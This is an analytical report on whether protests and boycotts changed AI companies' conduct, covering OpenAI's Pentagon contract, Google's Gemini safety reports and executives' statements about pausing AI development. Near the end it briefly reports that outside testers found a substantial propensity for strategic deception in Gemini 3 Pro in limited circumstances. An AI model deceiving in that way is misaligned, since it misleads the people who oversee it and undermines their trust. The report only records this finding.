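King's advice to companies has changed. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reported that a target's shares fell by an average of 0.5% when a boycott began and by 0.7% for each day of later national coverage. King concluded that a company with a high reputation was "better off conceding early". By 2017 activists of all political persuasions were targeting companies, and the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research quoted him saying that a company might do better to "wait it out". If his later advice was right, AI companies may have been sensible to stay silent.

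### Good publicity instead of a concession

A company can also respond to a campaign by publicising unrelated good works. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted the press releases that 221 boycott targets issued about activities such as disaster relief, environmental programmes and support for the arts. The companies issued an average of 2.42 each in the six months before a boycott and 3.37 in the six months after.

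Companies in general might have been issuing more of these releases, so McDonnell and King paired each target with a company that nobody was boycotting, of similar size and reputation, that had made a similar number of claims beforehand. They then compared the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. This isolates the effect of the boycotts as long as both groups would have changed in the same way without them. The targets' rate of good-works claims rose by about 58% relative to the other companies (regression coefficient 0.455; e^0.455 ≈ 1.58).

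None of the releases mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King argue that the companies wanted to distract people from the accusations without lending them credibility by replying. The increase was larger when newspapers covered the boycott more. It was also larger at well-regarded companies, unless they had already been heavily advertising their good works.

A safety report that an AI company publishes after a protest is a concession if the protesters had asked for one, but it may be no more than good publicity if they had asked for a pause. It is therefore important to compare what the company publishes with what the protesters wanted.

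### The cost of disruption and the cost of giving in

The political scientist Joseph Luders offers a simple account of why some targets give in. He compares the cost that protesters impose on a target with the cost of doing what they ask. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters*, set out the four responses that his model predicts:

| | Giving in is cheap | Giving in is expensive |
|---|---|---|
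| **Protest causes little disruption** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out |
| **Protest causes a lot of disruption** | Accommodator: gives in | Vacillator: wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Luders developed the model to explain how American civil rights campaigners won concessions in places where most white people opposed them. *The Calculus of Compromise* (Luders, 2010) argues that most white southerners preferred segregation but relatively few gained much from it, so they had less to lose by giving it up than their opinions suggested. The protests, meanwhile, could be very expensive for businesses. A Woolworth's manager in Greensboro, North Carolina, said that the 1960 sit-ins had cost the store about $200,000 and that its profits had halved. Woolworth's eventually agreed to integrate.

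OpenAI faces nearly the opposite situation when protesters ask it to pause. Pickets and the chain on the door of a closed office cost it almost nothing, while a pause would be enormously expensive. Luders's model therefore predicts that OpenAI will refuse.

The prediction changes if the demand is easy to meet, such as publishing a safety report or saying the company is open to a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did at Davos. When neither conceding nor holding out would do a company much harm, the model predicts that it will follow custom, so its rivals' behaviour may matter more than the protesters. The same company could then refuse one demand and grant another in the same month without being inconsistent.

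Turner and De Fazio found that William Craig, Northern Ireland's home affairs minister in 1968, didn't fit the model. He faced opposing pressure from civil rights marchers and loyalist supporters. The model predicts that he would waver, but he kept resisting the marchers even after he lost his job for it. The researchers conclude that the calculation needs to include beliefs and emotions.

Beliefs probably matter at AI companies too. An executive who thinks rivals would build the technology more recklessly will see a pause by one company as dangerous as well as expensive. Protests could become more disruptive without persuading that executive to pause.

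### What blockades do for moderate groups

Protesters may also influence a company indirectly, by changing public opinion. PauseAI worries that protesters who break the law will discredit the rest of the movement, but experiments on other movements suggest that such protesters can make moderate groups more popular.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants first read about a group whose tactics and goals were either moderate or radical. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking the entrances to meat producers' offices and dousing delivery trucks with blood, and some of the activists advocated violence.

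Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but increased support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, the moderate group's average support score was 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it didn't. Radical goals had no such effect on support. Simpson and colleagues attribute the result to contrast, with peaceful demonstrators looking more reasonable next to people who pour blood on trucks. They acknowledge that having participants read about the two groups in quick succession may have made this result more likely.

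Surveys in Britain found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Around the time of a campaign by the climate group Just Stop Oil on the M25 motorway, support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. But the surveys also found signs of polarisation, as people who had felt little connection to moderate climate groups tended to become less supportive of climate policies.

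Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which 178 psychology students in Australia and 511 people in the UK read about either a peaceful rally or a protest with blockades and spray paint. The disruptive protest could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement. *Do Words Matter* (2026) adds that people's opinions of climate activism are associated with how the media describe it as well as with the activists' tactics.

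If AI protests work the same way, Stop AI's blockades may have made PauseAI look more reasonable. However, participants in these experiments read clear descriptions of separate groups, while newspaper readers may not be able to tell AI protest groups apart. Even reporters turned to Holly Elmore after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

There is no known comparable experiment on AI protests. The climate and animal rights studies measured opinions, and a company may not change its policy just because a moderate group has become slightly more popular.

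### How far this applies to AI companies

The share-price findings are the hardest to apply. OpenAI's shares didn't trade publicly when Stop AI chained the company's doors in 2025, so there was no market price to fall. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026. King's method for protests needs 239 trading days of prices before a window that opens 20 days before the protest, so nobody could use it on Anthropic until about the end of 2027.

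Google's parent company has been publicly traded for years, but Google DeepMind is only one part of it. Few investors are therefore likely to have sold their shares over two men fasting in London.

The research can still apply to small protests. The number of protesters had no detectable effect on share prices, and the five people who picketed Microsoft in Brussels got a statement. But The New York Times had already covered every protest in King's sample, while PauseAI could find no press coverage of most of its early pickets, so size may still affect whether reporters come at all.

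Media attention could help or hurt AI protesters. The leading AI companies are constantly in the news, and investors reacted less to protests against companies that were already getting heavy coverage. But Kellogg School reported that boycotts of highly admired companies got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked ones, and coverage made concessions more likely.

The finding about workers may be the most useful one for AI protesters. The labour protests in King's sample didn't come from unions. In one of them, 200 school students in Minnesota walked out of class to support strikers at the food company Hormel. King and his co-author think investors took such protests as a sign of trouble in the workforce. AI companies depend on researchers who are hard to replace, so a protest that showed discontent among them would probably worry executives more than one that showed only the fears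 of outsiders.

The 25% base rate doesn't apply to demands for a pause, because it comes from a mixture of demands, some as small as withdrawing an advertisement, whereas a pause would interrupt an AI company's main business. It is a more reasonable starting point for a request to publish a safety report, provided that the protest gets national coverage.

### Testing a single case

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation would have left. Suppose an AI company changes a policy a month after a protest. An investigator would first find out when the company made the decision, which may have been long before the announcement. If a draft of the new policy existed before anyone at the company had heard of the demand, the protest didn't cause the change. The date of the protest matters less, because the company may have known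 for weeks that protesters were coming.

A close match between a change and the protesters' demand is weak evidence of their influence if customers, employees and senators were all asking for the same thing, but much stronger evidence if the company adopts a detail that only the protesters wanted. For example, if Claude began to carry Elliot Callender's warning that "AI might kill everyone", it would be hard to attribute the change to anyone else.

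Companies that protesters left alone provide a comparison. If they made the same change at the same time, a new law or a shift in the market is a more likely cause than the protest. But there are few frontier AI companies, and protesters have been to most of them. A company may also change its policy after watching protesters gather outside a rival. McDonnell and King decided against pairing each boycott target with a company in the same industry because one company's crisis can frighten its competitors.

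An investigator also has to look for evidence of each of the other possible causes. If cancelled accounts led to a decision about OpenAI's Pentagon contract, there should be internal reports about lost subscribers from the days before the decision. If a regulator prompted it, there should be letters between the regulator and the company.

The best evidence that a protest led to a change comes from records people made while they were deciding. Turner and De Fazio had such records for Northern Ireland. On October 5, 1968, police attacked civil rights marchers in Derry with batons in front of a television crew. A month later, ministers from Belfast and London met at Downing Street. According to the minutes, the British minister Alice Bacon said that television coverage of the riot had created strong feeling in Great Britain in favour of "one man – one vote". On November 22, Northern Ireland's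 government announced a package of reforms.

The minutes show how the march contributed to the reforms, a connection the dates alone would only have suggested. Television pictures created public pressure in Britain, and British ministers passed it on to Belfast. The minutes also record that Bacon argued for equal voting rights in local elections, which the package left out, so the pressure succeeded only in part.

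Internal records can also disprove a plausible explanation, such as the assumption that Craig banned most marches in Derry that November on police advice. A senior police officer had written to remind him that the police "did not advise you to impose a ban".

Outsiders have nothing comparable from AI companies. The OpenAI Slack messages that WIRED obtained were about security, not policy. That leaves public explanations from executives, who have reasons not to be fully candid. An executive who credits protesters invites more protests, so a denial is weak evidence that the protests had no effect. Praise for protesters is stronger evidence that they had one, because it is awkward to give, though it could also be an easy way to look responsive.

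Researchers describe two kinds of test for weighing this sort of evidence. A hoop test checks for something that must be there if the claim is true. Failing it rules the claim out, but passing it shows only that the claim could be true. One hoop test here is whether anyone involved in the decision knew about the protesters' demand before the company decided. A smoking-gun test checks for something that would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as a memo from the chief executive saying the company is changing its policy because of the protests. Passing it strongly supports the claim, but failing it weakens the claim only slightly, because most decisions don't produce such a memo even when protesters influenced them.

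### A worked example with invented numbers

The following arithmetic example uses only invented numbers to show how these tests differ.

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a protest made a difference to a policy, which is a 10% chance. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds according to how much more likely it would be if the protest had made a difference than if it hadn't:

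new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the protest made a difference ÷ probability if it didn't)

The investigator learns that the policy changed within a month of the protest. Suppose the probability of a change in that month is 0.5 if the protest made a difference and 0.3 if it didn't, since companies often change policies while an issue is in the news. The new odds are 1/9 × 0.5/0.3, or about 0.19 to 1. The chance that the protest made a difference has risen from 10% to about 16%.

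Suppose the investigator instead finds an internal memo that names the protest as the reason for the change. Such memos are rare, so the probability of finding one is only 0.2 even if the protest made a difference. If the protest made no difference, the probability is 0.01, because executives hardly ever credit protesters by mistake. The new odds are 1/9 × 0.2/0.01, or about 2.2 to 1, so the chance that the protest made a difference rises from 10% to about 69%.

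The table adds an invented hoop test and shows what happens when the investigator looks for each piece of evidence but doesn't find it. Each row starts again from 10%.

| Evidence | Probability if protest made a difference | Probability if it didn't | Chance if found | Chance if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy changed within a month | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16% | 7% |
| Decision-makers knew of the demand beforehand | 0.95 | 0.5 | 17% | 1% |
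| Internal memo names the protest | 0.2 | 0.01 | 69% | 8% |

The memo is strong evidence because it would be so unlikely if the protest had no influence, and the result depends heavily on that probability of 0.01. If the memo only listed the protest among several pressures, an investigator might put the probability at 0.05 instead, and finding the memo would raise the chance that the protest had an influence to just 31%.

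The last column applies only if the investigator could have found the evidence had it existed. Someone with no access to a company's files learns almost nothing from not having seen a memo. Investigators can also easily count the same evidence twice. If an executive repeats a memo's contents in an interview, the interview isn't independent evidence.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit is a useful comparison because the company explained it publicly. Current and former employees had been campaigning for more than a year for Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, under the name No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service).

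In May 2025 Microsoft said that concerns from employees and the public about media reports had prompted it to review whether the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It said it had found no evidence of this, but acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. Microsoft made no changes at that stage.

On August 6, The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Azure to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a second review on August 15. Later that month, protesters set up camp at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. On September 25, Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

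Smith said the company had opened the review because of The Guardian's article and had found evidence that supported parts of it. He thanked the newspaper for its reporting but did not credit the protesters.

The timing fits his account. The second review began before the encampment and the occupation, so neither could have prompted it, although they may have affected how it ended. The earlier protests could have mattered more, by making Microsoft take the article seriously sooner. In a roughly comparable case, Google employees held sit-ins over the company's Israeli cloud contract in April 2024, and Google fired dozens of workers and kept the contract.

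Smith's explanation is good evidence that the article mattered, because Microsoft had little to gain from admitting that a newspaper had found something its first review had missed. It is much weaker evidence that the protests didn't matter, since few executives would want to reward people who had just occupied their office. Records of how Microsoft decided in August to open the second review might show whether the protests mattered, but the company hasn't published any.

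## Whether contracts and safety reports changed after protests

In two disputes, enough text was published to compare the wording before and after the protests. One was about OpenAI's military work, and the other was about Google's safety reports for its Gemini models. Both companies moved some way towards their critics' positions, but OpenAI did so the day before the protest, and Google had several reasons to change besides the protest.

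### OpenAI's ban on military work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy barred "activities that have a high chance of causing harm" and gave "military and warfare" as an example. According to PauseAI, OpenAI deleted the ban on January 10 without announcing it. A week later, news broke that the company was taking on the Pentagon as a client.

When PauseAI and No AGI picketed OpenAI on February 12, they asked it to end that relationship and refuse all military clients. Holly Elmore thought the deletion fitted a pattern. In an interview that Jobs & Hire summarised, she pointed out that Sam Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, and that in November the board proved unable to. She asked what use a policy was if it didn't stop OpenAI from doing anything it wanted. The same doubt applied to her own demand, since OpenAI could have restored the ban and quietly deleted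 it again.

OpenAI is not known to have answered the protesters or restored the ban. Two years later, it greatly expanded the work they had asked it to stop by agreeing to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. The company says it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards weren't ready. Public criticism might have prolonged the delay, but OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that it did.

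### The Pentagon contract

OpenAI announced the classified deal late on Friday, February 27, 2026. Hours earlier, the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing a contract that lacked explicit limits. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, writes that Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that can decide to strike without direct human oversight.

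The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's name for the Defense Department. The document listed both of Anthropic's limits among OpenAI's own "red lines", but the contract terms it quoted were looser. The Pentagon could use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes". It agreed not to let the system direct weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so this limit depended partly on the Pentagon's own rules. It also agreed not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios pointed out that this wording did not cover location records, browsing histories or financial details that the government could buy from data brokers.

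OpenAI argued that practical safeguards made up for the loose wording. It would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve security-cleared employees. It also said that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which the contract didn't allow.

About three dozen people picketed OpenAI's headquarters on the evening of Tuesday, March 3. Many of the protesters who spoke to Platformer had recently switched from ChatGPT to another chatbot, as the QuitGPT boycott urged. They chanted against a "robot war" and an "AI surveillance state". Security guards enforced strict boundaries around OpenAI's property, according to Local News Matters, while protesters chalked "No killer robots" on the pavement. OpenAI did not respond to Platformer's request for comment.

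By then OpenAI had announced new terms. Axios reported that Altman had approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. Altman posted the new wording on X on Monday. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) is time-stamped 2:58 a.m. UTC on March 3, which was still Monday evening in San Francisco.

| San Francisco date and time | Event |
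|---|---|
| Friday, February 27, late | OpenAI announces the Pentagon deal |
| Saturday, February 28 | OpenAI publishes extracts from the contract |
| Monday, March 2 | Altman tells staff that OpenAI rushed the announcement, then posts new terms on X |
| Monday, March 2, 6:58 p.m. | Bloomberg's time stamp on its report of the changes |
| Tuesday, March 3, evening | Protesters picket OpenAI |
| Thursday, March 5 | The Pentagon says it has formally notified Anthropic that it is a supply-chain risk |

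AFP's *OpenAI says to 'amend' Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards* (2026) instead dates the announcement to Friday, probably by mistake, since that was the day of the original deal. Either way, OpenAI announced the change before the picket. Some protesters had already judged the new terms, including Niki Dupuis, who told Local News Matters that she had seen nothing to convince her that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's.

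### What the amendment changed

The new terms dealt with surveillance and left the weapons clause alone.

| Subject | Terms published February 28 | Changes announced March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking of Americans with "commercially acquired" personal data |
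| Military intelligence agencies | Must follow existing law when handling private information | No use by agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) without a further agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Human control where law or policy already requires it | No change |

The clause on bought data was a substantive change because it covered a practice the first version had left open. Nolan reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the new surveillance wording "a significant improvement" but noted that it didn't address autonomous weapons or claim to.

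Other lawyers questioned whether anyone could enforce the new limits. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument over whether the limits cover an analyst who collects Americans' data while looking for someone else. The exclusion of the NSA is also less firm than it sounds, because OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" it, but it doesn't appear in the two new clauses the company published. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", so the department apparently didn't think it had conceded much.

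Axios also reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. If signed, the amendment would be a concession on surveillance, but it would not satisfy protesters who wanted OpenAI to drop the contract or who opposed autonomous weapons.

### Why OpenAI went back to the Pentagon

In an internal post on Monday, which he later shared on X, Altman told employees that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on Friday. He wrote that the company had been trying to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, but that the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He separately said on X that "there was so much focus" on Americans' civil liberties that OpenAI wanted to make the point especially clear, including for purchased data.

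A large number of OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote on X that he thought OpenAI's Pentagon deal hadn't been worth making, and Nolan reported that his post had almost half a million views. Users were leaving too. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI amends Pentagon deal after backlash over surveillance concerns* (2026) mentions rising ChatGPT uninstalls, and Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store charts for the first time. These departures were public and benefited Anthropic, which OpenAI had just replaced at the Pentagon, though they may have been small next to ChatGPT's total audience. The Guardian put that audience at more than 900 million in a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'*.

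Protest in a broad sense therefore probably contributed to the amendment. People were urging one another to delete ChatGPT before OpenAI amended the contract, and Altman acknowledged that public attention mattered when he referred to "so much focus". Someone had also protested at OpenAI's San Francisco offices before the picket, by leaving chalk graffiti outside. Nolan mentions the graffiti in an article published on Tuesday morning, but doesn't say whether it appeared before Monday's announcement.

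The evidence that the picket led to the changes is much weaker, because the picket came after them. OpenAI could have acted because it knew protesters were coming, but Platformer called the picket "spur-of-the-moment", and the deal was only four days old. Later that week, Platformer wrote that OpenAI was reportedly negotiating more safeguards because the first changes had failed to reassure the public. The picket could have contributed to those talks, but they are not known to have produced any new wording, and the March 2 update is the only one on OpenAI's page about the agreement.

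The match between the new terms and the protesters' demands also doesn't show that the protests caused the change, because employees, customers and lawyers were worried about surveillance too. The amendment's most distinctive detail is its clause on bought data, and Nolan, citing The Atlantic, reports that Anthropic had sought similar guarantees in its own negotiations. OpenAI is more likely to have taken the idea from that dispute than from the protesters.

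Altman credited neither the picket nor the boycott for the amendment. Dario Amodei thought OpenAI's own staff mattered most, writing in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's original terms because it "cared about placating employees". Amodei was a competitor writing in anger, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and called its assessment out of date. But Altman did address his explanation to employees before sharing it with the public. Employees' objections and customers' departures are the most likely reasons for the amendment.

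### What Google had promised to publish

Google's dispute with PauseAI began with voluntary promises by the company. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on its most powerful new models that would include their limitations and safety test results. It accepted similar duties under a G7 code of conduct that October. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required it to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part.

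The Seoul promise let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a disproportionate degree, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The passages quoted in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* also set no deadline for publication. Google therefore had some room to argue that a late or vague report did not break the promise.

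Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. Within days it had made the model available to all its free users, potentially hundreds of millions of people. On April 2 it told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said there wasn't one yet because the release was "experimental".

Google published the first report, a short model card, on April 16, 22 days after the release. A model card describes how a company built and tested a model. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a fuller technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". According to TIME, Google added 17 pages of test results on April 28 and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google's May 9 card says that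 outsiders tested whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it gives only the company's internal results.

Google published a good deal of information before any protest, after journalists and policy experts had criticised the company. Fortune had asked Google whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model, and Google hadn't answered. Fortune also reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, had called the April model card "meager".

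### The protest and the parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on June 30, 2025, and staged a mock trial on the doorstep. The group had expected more than 100 people. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, later told TIME that other companies had apparently broken their promises too, and that the group focused on Google because its AI lab was nearby.

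In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI demands that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all its future models, and name the government agencies and independent organisations that tested each model, with the exact dates.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson did respond to the local newspaper, telling Loubser in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that the company would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting" as the technology changed. The statement included no commitment that anyone could check.

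PauseAI then took its demands to politicians. Its volunteers emailed their members of parliament, and on August 29 the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis with 60 signatories from the UK's parliaments and assemblies, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) repeats the protest's three demands word for word and now has 63 parliamentary signatories.

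This time Google's answer was more specific. It said it was keeping its promises, as it also told Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. It told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google added that the institute had received the model only after its release on March 25. That admission strengthened the critics' case, because the Seoul commitments were about assessing risks before deployment.

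### How Google documented its later models

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in preview on November 18, 2025, and published a model card and safety results with it. The newsletter thezvi called this an improvement on the month-long wait for those documents with Gemini 2.5, but complained that Google still had not named the external testers.

That complaint is only partly right. In the launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) said that the company had given the UK institute early access and obtained independent assessments from "Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and more". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises outside tests on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and sabotage, but it calls the testers of Gemini 3 Pro only "third party evaluator(s)". It does name Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a laboratory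 trial on biological threats, but that trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers therefore can't tell which evaluator made which finding about the new model, or when.

| PauseAI's demand | What Google did for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| Count a model as deployed once the public can use it | Published safety results with the public preview, but no new definition is known |
| Publish a timeline for reports on all future models | None known |
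| Name every outside tester and give exact dates | Named the UK institute and three companies, without dates |

Google met the first demand in practice. In April 2025 it had delayed publishing safety results because a model was "experimental", but in November it published them alongside a preview. It didn't promise to do the same for future releases, and it could drop the practice more easily than a published rule.

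The pattern was harder to judge for Gemini 4 Argon. According to Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026), Google first gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026. Google published a post about its safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), on October 13. The gap doesn't necessarily matter under PauseAI's definition, which concerns public access. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a general section on independent external testing and another on outside tests related to weapons of mass destruction, so such testing has remained part of Google's reports.

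Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company tests models for severe risks, still leaves most of the judgement to Google. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, judged it an improvement but found "limited external accountability".

### Did PauseAI change Google's reporting?

The best evidence for PauseAI's influence is Google's answer to TIME in August 2025. Journalists had asked in April whether governments had tested the model, but Google answered only when TIME was about to publish the parliamentarians' letter. PauseAI had written the letter's demands, recruited the signatories through its volunteers and given TIME the story. Without the letter, TIME would have had less reason to ask again and Google less reason to answer.

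Google may also have had more to disclose by August. It gave the UK institute the model after the release, so in early April it might truthfully have answered that no government had tested it yet. But the institute must have had the model for some time by late August, and Google is not known to have disclosed this until the letter was about to be published.

The June picket's effect is harder to establish than the letter's. PauseAI could have emailed members of parliament without first protesting outside Google's office. The protest may have recruited or encouraged some of the volunteers who sent those emails, but there is no known evidence that it did.

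The change in November has more explanations besides the protest. Google had promised its fuller technical report in April, and PauseAI's own timeline, written before the protest, already mentions further technical reports. Google had also partnered with the UK institute on testing since November 2023, long before the dispute, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). The extra time for safety tests on Gemini 3's Deep Think mode also had a precedent. SecurityBrief reported that Google had said it was taking extra time to test the previous Deep Think, which it announced in May 2025, a month before the protest.

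European law was another pressure. The EU has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, and an example framework based on it by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes headings for "safety and security model reports" and "independent external assessors". The title of Google's Gemini 4 report is close to the first of these. Google's Gemini 3 Pro report refers to its "systemic risk assessment", and systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. These similarities are more distinctive than anything linking the reports to PauseAI, though they don't prove that the code caused the change.

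OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 without a safety report and published one 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. By August, TIME noted, it had released GPT-5 with a report on the same day, though no protesters are known to have asked it to. Google might also have become more punctual without PauseAI. But xAI had still published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July, so not every company was adopting prompt reporting.

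Google's disclosure to TIME and its Gemini 3 reports both came after PauseAI's campaign, but they met only some of its demands. Journalists and policy experts had also asked for the things Google did, such as publishing on time and saying whether the government had tested the model. Google is not known to have adopted PauseAI's two most distinctive demands, a published timeline for all future reports and exact testing dates. It made the August disclosure to TIME in response to questions about PauseAI's letter, but no direct evidence links the later reports to the campaign.

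The campaign therefore probably got Google to name its testers sooner than it otherwise would have. The later reports changed substantively, but the campaign's effect on them is much less certain. People who tried Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 had no safety report, while those who tried Gemini 3 Pro that November could read that outside testers had found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. They could not read which testers had found it.

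## Whether company leaders moved toward a conditional pause

PauseAI could check Google's safety reports against a list of demands, but it is harder to tell whether anyone has met the demand for a conditional pause. Company leaders have mostly responded to that demand in interviews and essays, where a favourable remark can sound like a promise.

Michaël Trazzi first demanded a conditional pause during his hunger strike in September 2025. His opening statement, reproduced in the forum post *hunger strike 2 this time in front of deepmind*, made a much broader appeal to Google DeepMind's managers and staff to "do everything in their power to stop the race". He then asked Demis Hassabis to state publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so.

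By March 2026, Stop the AI Race had slightly changed the promise it wanted from companies. A company would have to pause only if its rivals credibly stopped and independent auditors confirmed it. Under the earlier version, rivals just had to agree to stop. The change made the promise safer to give, because no company would have to rely on a rival's word.

### What Hassabis said at Davos

In January 2026 Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis at Davos, the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum. She asked him to imagine that all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause developing bigger models so that regulation and society could catch up. "Would you advocate for that?" she asked. He replied, "I think so." The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces a longer extract, which the journalist Robert Wright had published in his newsletter.

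Hassabis then said he had long dreamed that, as AGI came close, the best researchers would work on the final steps together in an international body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would help decide what people wanted from the technology. This would end the race between companies without pausing the work. He also warned that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

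Hassabis's answer fell short of Trazzi's demand. Trazzi wanted Google DeepMind to promise to pause if the other major companies agreed to do the same. Chang asked Hassabis only what he would advocate, so his answer stated a position without committing the company to anything. His condition was also stricter than Trazzi's.

Stop The AI Race described Hassabis's position accurately at first. In its invitation to the March 2026 march, the group wrote that he was "open to" a conditional pause but saw international coordination as a bottleneck. By its next march, it was calling a conditional pause "the main ask" of the 2025 protest and writing that Hassabis had already said he was open to one. A reader could easily have concluded that he had granted the demand.

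Hassabis also discussed the pace of development in a joint session with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked whether a popular backlash might push governments into doing "stupid things". Hassabis said that fears about jobs were reasonable. Later in his answer, he said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get this right, but would require coordination.

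Amodei said he wished he had Hassabis's longer timeline of five to ten years. When Minton Beddoes pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. But if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident that we can work out" that problem.

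In its March invitation, Stop The AI Race made this sound firmer, writing that Amodei would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. He may have used those words elsewhere at Davos, but he didn't mention a pause in this exchange. His condition was also different, because the marchers wanted Chinese companies to stop too, while he wanted to deny those companies the chips to keep up.

### What Hassabis had said before the hunger strike

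Hassabis had been open to a pause in some form for years. In March 2022, Hannah Fry, the presenter of Google DeepMind's podcast, asked him whether the company had a responsibility to "hit pause" at any point. He answered "Potentially", according to *DeepMind*, a set of excerpts from the podcast. He said he had always imagined that the moment might come as AGI got closer. That November he told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025).

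He was much less receptive to the best-known proposal for a pause. In 2023 he declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month moratorium. He has since said that a pause was no use unless the whole world joined, including China, and asked who would have monitored it. He also thought a long moratorium could backfire, because chips would keep improving while research stood still, and far more people would have the computing power to build dangerous systems when it ended.

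In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that rules on AI work only if most nations agree to them. He compared the problem to climate change, on which countries seemed to be cooperating less. AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reported similar remarks that June, three months before the hunger strike.

His condition at Davos was therefore an old one, but his attitude to a pause that met it may have changed. When he explained his refusal to sign the 2023 letter, he argued that even a worldwide moratorium might do harm. In January 2026 he said he would probably advocate a pause if everyone joined. That is a shift towards the protesters, though he had predicted it in 2022, when he said a pause might make sense as AGI approached.

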